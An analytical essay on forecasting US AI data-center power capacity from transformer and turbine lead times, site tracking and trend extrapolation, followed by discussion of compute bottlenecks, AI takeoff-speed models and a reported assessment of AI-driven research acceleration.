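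The two months attributed to suppliers may have little to do with transformers or switchgear, since the executive was talking about suppliers in general. But late parts can disrupt later work, so some of the four or five months of installation delay may have started with a supplier. The split between the two delays is only approximate.

The length of the delay also depends on the schedule used to measure it. The site was four or five months late, rather than six or seven, when measured against the published target of 50 MW by September. It was very early compared with the 18 to 24 months that Goldman gives for a typical data center once it has permits. A tracker that records only whether a project met its announced date would count one of the industry's fastest builds as a failure.

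Core Scientific planned to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave at its campus in Denton, Texas, by the end of 2025. It reported trouble with permits, a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 chips, bad weather and construction delays. In late October, satellite images showed several buildings without chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer also contributed to the delays. A forecaster might have used a survey of transformer lead times to estimate how long a replacement would take, but could not have used it to predict the explosion or any of the problems the company reported.

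## Do equipment data improve on the trend for frontier compute?

Equipment data probably improve on the trend for total AI power capacity in the United States from about 2028, but they add little for the largest training run before about 2030. The target matters because a survey of transformer lead times might help predict how much capacity the whole country adds, even though it could not have predicted the delays at one campus in Denton.

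### The three forecasters

A trend forecaster extends past growth and ignores equipment. A supply forecaster ignores past growth, adds up the power that factories and grids can deliver to AI, and assumes that developers will use all of it. A capped forecaster follows the trend until it exceeds supply:

capped forecast = the smaller of the trend forecast and the supply forecast

A cap based on equipment data can only lower a forecast, so it helps only when the trend is too high. Extrapolations of power have so far been too low, which a cap could not have corrected.

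Adjusting for lead times might even have made forecasts of frontier compute worse. By the end of 2023, the average wait for a power transformer had risen from about 78 weeks to 127 in under two years. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the record for IT power at one site rose fourfold, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. A forecaster could reasonably have responded to the longer waits by predicting slower growth at the largest sites, but that forecast would have been less accurate than the unadjusted trend. The record might have risen faster still if transformers had been plentiful.

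### Working out 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power. The estimate multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Actual use was lower because some chips were not yet installed and installed chips rarely all run at full power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. Applied to the 30 GW, that share implies roughly 21.6 GW of US capacity.

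The trend forecast assumes that the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency improves by 40% a year, so electricity demand grows 1.79-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). The 2.5-fold rate is cautious. At the longer-run rate of 3.3-fold that Epoch AI has measured since 2022, the US total would reach about 1,000 GW in mid-2030, more than the peak demand of the entire US grid.

The stricter estimates of new US power supply by the end of 2030 range from 58 GW of gas and solar to 140 GW with flexible demand. In the low case here, AI gets half of the 58 GW. In the high case, it gets all 140 GW, which is a ceiling because other users need power too. Both cases assume the new power arrives at an even pace from the end of 2025.

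The trend for the largest run starts from the roughly 150 MW that Grok 3's training drew in early 2025 and grows 2.2-fold a year. The supply forecaster has to guess what share of national capacity one run could use. OpenAI has 10% to 15% of the world's operating compute, which is equivalent to at most about a fifth of the US total. If the leading developer has a fifth and puts half of it into one run, that run uses a tenth of US capacity.

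| Target (facility power) | Trend alone | Supply alone | Trend capped by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI total, mid-2028 | 92 GW | 36–92 GW | 36–92 GW |
| US AI total, mid-2030 | 290 GW | 48–148 GW | 48–148 GW |
| Largest run, mid-2028 | 2.2 GW | 3.6–9.2 GW | 2.2 GW |
| Largest run, mid-2030 | 10.6 GW | 4.8–14.8 GW | 4.8–10.6 GW |

In mid-2028 the trend for the total matches the supply ceiling, so the trend can be right only if AI gets all the new capacity. Two years later the trend is about twice the ceiling. Reaching 290 GW would take around 100 GW of new US capacity each year after mid-2028. Siemens Energy expects worldwide gas turbine orders of 110 to 120 GW a year in that period. The supply estimate leaves out fuel cells, gas engines and turbines from smaller makers, but to meet the trend, those would have to provide more than all the other new sources combined.

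Cost is another reason to doubt the 290 GW. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that price, building 100 GW a year would cost $3 trillion, around a tenth of US GDP. Epoch AI says the country was spending 1.4% of GDP on computing infrastructure in early 2026. A forecaster who looked only at budgets would therefore have rejected the trend too, but equipment data are still useful for estimating how far below it the total will fall.

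The trend has held so far, and it implies that the United States will add 17 GW of AI capacity in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts only 13.6 GW for data centers of every kind, but if that figure is IT power, it converts to about 18 GW of facility power, which would not conflict with the trend.

National supply does not limit the largest run in mid-2028. The trend implies that the run will need 2.2 GW, and even the low supply case allows 3.6 GW. If the developer puts a third of its capacity into the run instead of half, the low case falls to 2.4 GW, which is still just enough. By mid-2030 the trend is within the supply range, so a supply cap may or may not lower the forecast.

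If chips improve on the GB200 by 40% a year from mid-2025 and utilization stays at 35%, the 2.2 GW run would total about 1.6×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, and the 10.6 GW run about 1.5×10^29. Training for nine months instead would multiply both totals by 2.7.

Extrapolating the training compute trend directly gives much larger numbers. Epoch AI's rate of 5-fold a year, starting from Grok 4, leads to 6×10^28 FLOP in mid-2028 and 1.6×10^30 in mid-2030. Even with nine months of training, those runs would need about 3.2 GW and 41 GW. The 2028 run is feasible, but the 2030 run would take 28% to 86% of all the AI power in the supply forecast, and switching to 8-bit numbers would at best halve that. Supply data therefore rule out the fastest version of the trend for the largest run, though only for 2030.

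### Why one run can escape a national shortage

A 5 GW site in 2028 would be more than one and a half times as large as any that Epoch AI now expects by then, but it would need only a small share of the equipment on order. Five gigawatts is 4.3% of the 116 GW of orders and reservations that Jaffe reports for GE Vernova. A site that generates all its own power also needs spare turbines, which would bring its total to perhaps 6.5 GW. That is 5.6% of GE Vernova's orders and reservations, and about a third of what the company signed in one quarter.

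The share is similar for transformers. By Yao and Dvorkin's ratios, 5 GW of load with its own generation needs about 12 GVA of transformers, or 2% of the 504 GVA of equipment they expect the country to need in 2027. If the power comes through the grid, the figure rises to 35 GVA, or 7%, because the electricity passes through more transformers.

Suppose a shortage cuts national deliveries of electrical equipment by 30%. A buyer who needs 5% of the usual total can still get everything by paying more or ordering earlier, leaving other buyers to absorb the whole shortfall. If that buyer is the developer of the largest training run, the run doesn't shrink at all.

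The reverse can happen too. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Abilene site from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW. Total capacity stayed the same, but the capacity OpenAI could devote to one run at the site was 43% smaller than planned. Equipment order data would not have shown this change.

### When outbidding others doesn't work

A frontier developer can easily outbid a rural utility or a solar company, but outbidding another frontier developer is harder. Five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a growing share of the competition for equipment comes from equally rich buyers. Epoch AI's November ranking includes five sites planned to reach 1.5 to 2.3 GW of IT power in 2027 or 2028. Together they need 9.1 GW, plus power for cooling, and their owners want much of the same equipment in the same two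 years.

Some parts are scarce for every buyer. If Reinhausen can make only a limited number of tap changers this year, paying a premium affects who gets them but not how many are made. A site that needs 30 large transformers but has bushings for only 20 can't get the missing bushings at any price unless another buyer gives some up.

Local limits matter more for a single site than for the total. A 5 GW campus in Texas would use most of the capacity that flexible demand could free up on the grid there, and it could not use spare capacity in Ohio. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW training run could be split between a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, each needing less than 1 GW, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. It also reports that developers have so far linked separate campuses for training only below frontier scale. Local limits are therefore likely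 to apply in 2028 and may matter less by 2030.

The largest site is whichever of several contenders gets there first, so a delay to one pipeline in New Mexico shouldn't change a forecast of the record much. If five sites each had an independent, even chance of missing a deadline, all five would miss it only once in 32 times. But delays are often not independent, and Epoch AI's own forecasts provide an example.

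### Tracking sites one by one

Epoch AI's site database offers a middle way between extending a trend and adding up national supply. It now covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, up from 13 sites and about 15% at its launch in November 2025. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished. If images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing then, Epoch AI postpones the date until the equipment appears. Late equipment therefore changes the forecast for a site directly, and forecasters don't have to guess how a national average applies to it.

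At launch, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would each reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026. The later dates in the table come from its September and November 2026 data, with IT power converted to facility power using Epoch's usual factors of 1.2 to 1.4.

| Site | Predicted in November 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
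| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | still 0.8–0.9 GW in September |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | by November 2026 |

All five sites were late, most of them by two to eight months, although Epoch AI made the predictions less than nine months ahead. If early and late had been equally likely and the sites independent, the chance of all five being late would have been 1 in 32. It is more likely that the predictions were too optimistic or that something delayed all five. Epoch AI's revisions to its estimates of the sites' power may also explain part of the lateness. Most of the errors are within the margin of six months either way that Epoch AI allows for dates, but a forecaster should now expect errors on the late side.

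Predictions for later years have moved further. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027, and it now expects May 2028. Between its June and September 2026 datasets, Epoch AI moved the expected date for an expansion of Amazon's Madison site from September 2026 to March 2028, and pushed back the date for one at Ridgeland by a year.

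Plans have predicted total capacity better than capacity at individual sites. An older Epoch AI list, apparently from 2025, includes six large US projects due in 2026, totaling about 5.3 GW. By autumn 2026, roughly three-quarters of that capacity was running. Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta had reached their planned capacity, and Colossus 2, the largest, had about 85% of its planned power. The Wisconsin site had about a third, and Nebius's New Jersey site had less than a quarter.

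Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a review of the seven US sites in OpenAI's $500 billion program, shows how hard it can be to measure even existing capacity. It first put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW, after satellite images suggested that four of the site's eight buildings were finished. Six days later, Epoch AI halved the figure because Oracle, which runs the site, had published a post implying that only 200 MW of IT power was in use. Although Abilene is one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, the images could not show how many of its racks were switched on.

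The corrected forecast has been accurate so far. It was for 0.6 GW in late May and the full 1.2 GW in the last quarter of 2026, and by early November Epoch AI estimated about 1.15 GW. The forecast covered half a year at a site where the buildings were already up.

The review's dates for 2028 deserve less trust. Construction at five other sites, with 8.1 GW planned in total, began at different times between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, yet all five were due to finish in the last quarter of 2028. The shared date probably comes from the program's overall target rather than from evidence at each site. Epoch AI still lists one of the five, Project Jupiter, for 2028, but SemiAnalysis doesn't expect it to have any power until 2029.

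Epoch AI has also compared its site projections with the trend for the largest site. At the end of August 2026, the fitted line was at about 1,140 MW, already above the actual record of 946 MW, held by Colossus 2.

| Date | Projected record-holder | Projected IT power | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,280 MW |
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1,710 MW |
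| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 1,676 MW | 3,440 MW |
| March 2028 | New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 4,090 MW |
| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 4,650 MW |

The three records projected for 2028 are about half the size the trend predicts and fall below its 90% prediction interval. When Epoch AI fitted a line with a bend to all 11 past and projected records, growth slowed from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year where the projections begin. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend rests on six past records and an error of a few months in their dates can change it a lot. The database omits projects that have not started, but this should matter little for May 2028, because most sites that could set a record by then need to be under construction already. If the projected dates slip again, the records will fall further below the trend.

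New Carlisle has now set the October 2026 record. It had about 1,037 MW by early November, as projected, while the trend gave about 1,330 MW. This is weak evidence in favor of site tracking, because Epoch AI made the projection only weeks ahead and the difference is within Epoch AI's margin of error.

Even at half the trend for sites, Fairwater Wisconsin would have 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, more than the 2.2 GW the largest training run would need in mid-2028 to stay on its own trend. A slowdown at the largest site would therefore limit the largest run only if developers used well under the site's full power for that run, and they may do so.

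### How far ahead orders are useful

Epoch AI (2025) concluded in November that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. At the sites it tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the fastest time was xAI's own projection. Epoch AI counts from when workers clear the land, so these figures exclude the time spent buying the land and ordering equipment.

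If a site takes two years to build and opens in December 2028, satellites can first detect it in December 2026. With the average lead time of 128 weeks, its owner had to order the main transformers by June 2026, about six months earlier. The owner would have had to order a large gas turbine even before that.

For forecasts up to about two years ahead, satellite images and permits are better evidence than equipment orders because they show which sites are being built and how far along they are. Orders are most informative roughly two to four years ahead, when construction hasn't started but the equipment must already be in a factory's schedule. Manufacturers rarely say which project an order is for, so in that window their data can improve a forecast of total capacity much more than a forecast of the largest site.

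The orders are a poor guide beyond four years because manufacturers can build new factories in that time. A transformer plant takes only two or three years to build, so supply in 2031 will depend partly on plants that no one has yet decided to build, and today's long queues give manufacturers a reason to build them. For a forecast made in December 2026, the orders are useful for the period from about the end of 2028 to the end of 2030.

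Order data also need to be recent. The 62 GW of orders and reservations that GE Vernova (2025) reported for the third quarter of 2025 implied a wait of 3.1 years at annual output of 20 GW. Nine months later, the implied wait was 5.8 years. A forecaster still using the autumn figure the following summer would have underestimated a new customer's wait for a turbine by more than two years.

### What slowed the growth in chips?

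The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. If a power shortage caused the slowdown, equipment data might have predicted it, which would be a strong reason to use them in forecasts.

The evidence points more toward chip supply as the constraint. In March 2026 an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November, still describes demand as exceeding supply. The total computing power of the TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If buyers had run out of places to plug chips in, they should have started to cut their orders.

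That doesn't entirely rule out a power shortage. CSIS says that the largest cloud companies own chips they can't power, and a company may keep buying chips for a while to keep its place with the manufacturer. A power shortage would then appear in sales figures only after a delay. Unsold chips, or a fall in chip prices while data centers stayed full, would be better evidence of a power shortage.

Financing looks more likely to become a constraint later than now. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth will depend more on borrowing. In August it studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Weak demand is also an unlikely constraint. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals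 for data centers of more than 100 MW worldwide in the first half of the year, although proposals cost little to make.

The simplest explanation is that 2023 was an exceptional year and chip factories have been the main limit since. If so, the slowdown is not evidence for or against the usefulness of transformer or turbine data in forecasting. A forecaster who tracked memory and packaging plants would have had a better chance of predicting the slowdown, as Dean's fairly accurate forecast of the chip stock suggests.

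### A test that would settle it

Epoch AI's comparison of its site projections with the trend is close to a direct test, but it includes no supply forecast, and most of the dates it covers are still in the future. A full test needs forecasts fixed in advance, a scoring rule and an independent measure of what happened.

Each December, the trend, supply and capped forecasters would each publish 90% intervals for US AI power capacity and the power of the largest site one, two, three and four years ahead. The largest site has to stand in for the largest training run because developers seldom disclose training compute. A fourth forecaster should predict capacity site by site, since that is the method equipment data have to beat at short range.

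The interval score, a standard rule for judging ranges, suits this purpose. If *L* and *U* are the base-2 logarithms of the two ends of the interval, then for a 90% interval:

score = (*U* − *L*) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the interval, if it falls outside)

The distance is also in base-2 logarithms, so one unit is a doubling. Lower scores are better. A very wide range raises the score because of its width, and a narrow range raises it sharply if the outcome falls outside it.

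Epoch AI's trend gives an interval of about 2.7 to 8.1 GW of IT power for the largest site in May 2028. Suppose a site-by-site forecaster gives 1.5 to 3.5 GW.

| Outcome | Trend's score | Site forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 GW | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 GW | 1.6 | 9.1 |

To see whether equipment data help, compare average scores over many forecasts:

improvement = 1 − (capped forecaster's average score ÷ trend forecaster's average score)

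A positive number means the supply data improved on the trend. Each quantity and forecast range should have its own calculation, because the most likely result is an improvement for the national total three or four years ahead but no improvement for the largest site next year.

The judges can estimate the total from chip sales, the chips' rated power and the US share of shipments. These figures cover chips sold rather than chips running, so the judges should also collect metered demand from utilities where they can get it. For the largest site, they could use satellite and thermal images, permits and company filings. Epoch AI publishes both the trend and the site projections, so another group should measure the results.

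The main difficulty is the small number of outcomes. The record for largest site changed only six times in about two years, and two of those changes were New Carlisle raising its own record. Scoring every tracked site, not just the largest, would give many more results, though a national shortage would affect those sites together.

A backtest would give an answer sooner. Turbine order books and transformer surveys are dated, so a researcher could forecast 2026 using only what was public at the end of 2023 and 2024. The researcher would have to fix the rules before looking at the results, especially the share of supply that goes to AI, because with hindsight it is easy to pick a share that makes the cap fit.

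## What do equipment lead times imply about takeoff speed?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far exceeding them. If takeoff lasts ten years, developers can order turbines and transformers as they go, and how quickly factories can make them will help determine how fast takeoff goes. If it lasts six months, almost nothing developers order after it starts will arrive before it ends.

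### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff from an earlier point, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson discusses the later period, from AI that equals human professionals to superintelligence, in less detail, but guesses that it would take under a year.

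The central quantity in the model is effective compute, which combines the size of the largest training run with the quality of its algorithms:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

An algorithm that gets the same result with half the arithmetic doubles the software term. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would put the gap at nearly 100,000-fold. Comparisons of human and animal brains suggest a gap of only about 100-fold. He considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

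Davidson starts with a simple calculation in which rising human investment alone would increase effective compute by a bit over 3-fold a year, or 10,000-fold in eight years.

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, full model | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automating research and other work | 5 years |
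| Median across the range of possible inputs | 3 years |

Automation shortens takeoff because each improvement in AI speeds up the next. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so research output doubles. Running many more AIs on the automated half raises output further, but the human tasks limit the gain. Under Davidson's assumptions, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³, or 2 to 8 times for half the tasks and 4 to 64 times for three-quarters. Faster research then produces more effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks.

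Davidson's simulations give a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 12.5 years. He assumes that worldwide spending on computing and FLOP per dollar each start out doubling about every three years, which together make physical compute grow 1.6-fold a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing faster, at 2.5-fold a year, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because his isn't limited to AI chips.

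### Before, during and after takeoff

Late equipment can delay the start of takeoff. New AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, a tenfold rise in compute, or 3.3 doublings, takes 30 months. If shortages stretched the doubling time to 18 months, it would take 60 months.

A shortage would delay AI less than it delays compute, because algorithms improve too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. At 3.5-fold, a tenfold rise in *effective* compute takes about 13 months now. With the slower doubling time for compute, it would take 16 months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but 25 months if their progress slowed in proportion to compute growth. The length of the delay therefore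 depends heavily on whether better algorithms require more compute.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Lead times rise from almost nothing for rented chips to two or three years for a very large data center or power plant, and four or five years for a new chip factory. Investors are also likely to wait to see what one step earns before paying for the next. If past growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. At least one of the construction times now looks too long. Epoch AI cited an expected date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion, but its later data show the site setting a record in January 2028.

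Equipment ordered after takeoff begins matters only if takeoff lasts longer than the equipment's lead time. Davidson's median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, or about 151 weeks, and the average lead time for a power transformer is 128 weeks. A developer who ordered a transformer on the first day would therefore receive it about 23 weeks before takeoff ended. In the fastest tenth of his cases, takeoff ends within 42 weeks, well before the transformer would arrive.

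Even then, compute isn't completely fixed, because equipment from earlier orders keeps arriving. At the current rate of growth in chip sales, capacity could rise about 1.6-fold in six months. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research. If its compute is split equally between training, experiments and inference, moving all the inference share to experiments would double the compute for experiments, but the developer could do this only once and would lose its revenue.

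After takeoff, factory output limits how fast physical expansion can go. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Electrical equipment affects each differently. Better software runs on existing chips, so it needs no new electrical equipment. If AI compressed five years of gains in chip efficiency into one, a site could do 5.4 times as much computing with no new transformer, provided chip factories could make the new design. A larger total stock of chips needs more power, however, and GE Vernova's current expansion plan raises turbine output by only half between 2026 and 2030.

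### Can research effort replace compute?

Fixed compute doesn't by itself rule out a fast takeoff. AI research needs labor, to think of ideas and write code, and compute, to run the experiments that test them. If enough extra labor can make up for a shortage of experiments, progress could speed up on the chips that already exist. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

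pace of progress = [½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labor^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed amount of compute caps progress however much labor there is. The table shows how many times faster software would improve with compute held fixed.

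| *ρ* | *σ* | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI has used an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing to argue that any software-only acceleration would soon end. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ceiling of about six times the current pace. But at that pace, six years of software progress would happen in one year if ideas did not get harder to find.

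They probably do, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this in their model:

rate of software improvement = *θ* × software^*φ* × (research effort)^*λ*

The CES formula combines compute and labor into research effort. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *θ* is a constant. The requirements for an intelligence explosion, in which software improves ever faster on fixed compute, differ in each case.

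| Labor and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Complements (*σ* < 1) | *φ* > 1 |
| In between (*σ* = 1) | *φ* + labor's weight × *λ* > 1 |
| Substitutes (*σ* > 1) | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

The condition for complements, *φ* above 1, is very demanding. If it held, a constant number of human researchers with constant compute could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. But their conditions concern whether acceleration continues indefinitely. A burst that leveled off at 30 times today's pace would not meet them, but it would still be a very fast takeoff.

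### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute easily substitutes for staff, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. Data from 27 company-years give *σ* = 2.58, well into the range for substitutes.

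The second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. Realistic tests of new ideas may need to grow with frontier models, so Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. This version gives *σ* = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

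Random error can't easily explain the gap, since one estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the other is more than two below. But the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the later paper on time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training used only a tenth of total compute for research and development, which makes experimental compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. Using the wrong ratio would not change the estimate of *σ* if the true ratio was constant, but if it shifted over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong, especially in the version that counts experiments.

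### The case for acceleration on fixed compute

Davidson answers the bottleneck argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). Estimates of *ρ* from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the company's best would speed up progress sixfold.

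Another argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. One objection is that only experiments near the frontier count, and these need more compute as models grow. Davidson responds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against perfect complementarity, but much weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because the total compute for smaller experiments grew rapidly throughout.

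Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. With unlimited brilliant labor, a company could choose experiments better, stop failing ones early and optimize all of its code, so he doubts that the maximum speed-up is below 10 and somewhat doubts that it is below 30. This puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0, where the table above shows little difference until labor has grown far more than 100-fold. His estimate depends mostly on this judgment about ceilings, which rests on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning rather than measurement. He grants that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

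He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is about four years of progress at recent rates of growth in compute and algorithms. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden later put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

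Limits on training and inference compute could also hold back a takeoff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these, along with experimental compute, as a separate possible bottleneck. An algorithm for training better models helps only after a developer has used it to train one, and a six-month takeoff has room for one 100-day run and most of another. Shorter runs are possible, but halving a run's length on the same chips also halves its compute. Some formal models leave these limits out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labor can replace human labor but omits bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion may be too easy to meet.

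### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which better algorithms depend entirely on experimental compute. They measured progress by time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The evaluation group METR found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

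Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute. Compute and time horizon have both grown at steady rates, and from this they derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months instead of every 7.

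To test the rule, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay roughly the same and only compute varies. A single slope on a logarithmic scale explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard this as decisive because they tested only two families.

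For the forecast they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows.

| Tasks that AI can complete | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One week long, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One month long, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month long, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the period when compute growth is slow. If the flattening at the top of the data is real, the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two. The slowdown in this forecast comes from spending plans, but in the model, a transformer shortage that cut compute growth by the same amount would cause the same delays.

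Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about algorithms rules out a software-only acceleration. They also tried a version in which algorithms depend on human researchers as well as compute. In that version, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%. But it assumes that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and automated research could add labor much faster.

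By the same formula, if compute were completely fixed, research labor would need to grow roughly 60-fold a year to keep time horizons doubling every seven months. A company that replaced a few thousand researchers with AI might manage that briefly. After that, it could run more AI researchers on the same chips only by making its software more efficient. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI in which a 10% increase in labor eventually improves software by about 6.4%. At that rate, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and the acceleration would die out. Even if labor could fully replace compute, the figure would be 9.5%, just short of the 10% needed for a self-sustaining loop.

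This calculation includes extra copies of an AI but not gains in intelligence, which could easily change the result. Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion about the same case, judging the returns to software research "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if there is no hard compute bottleneck. The dispute is therefore about how quickly ideas get harder to find as well as how far labor can replace compute.

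### Acceleration at Anthropic

AI already speeds up AI research, and the best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

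METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up comes mainly from an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

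METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

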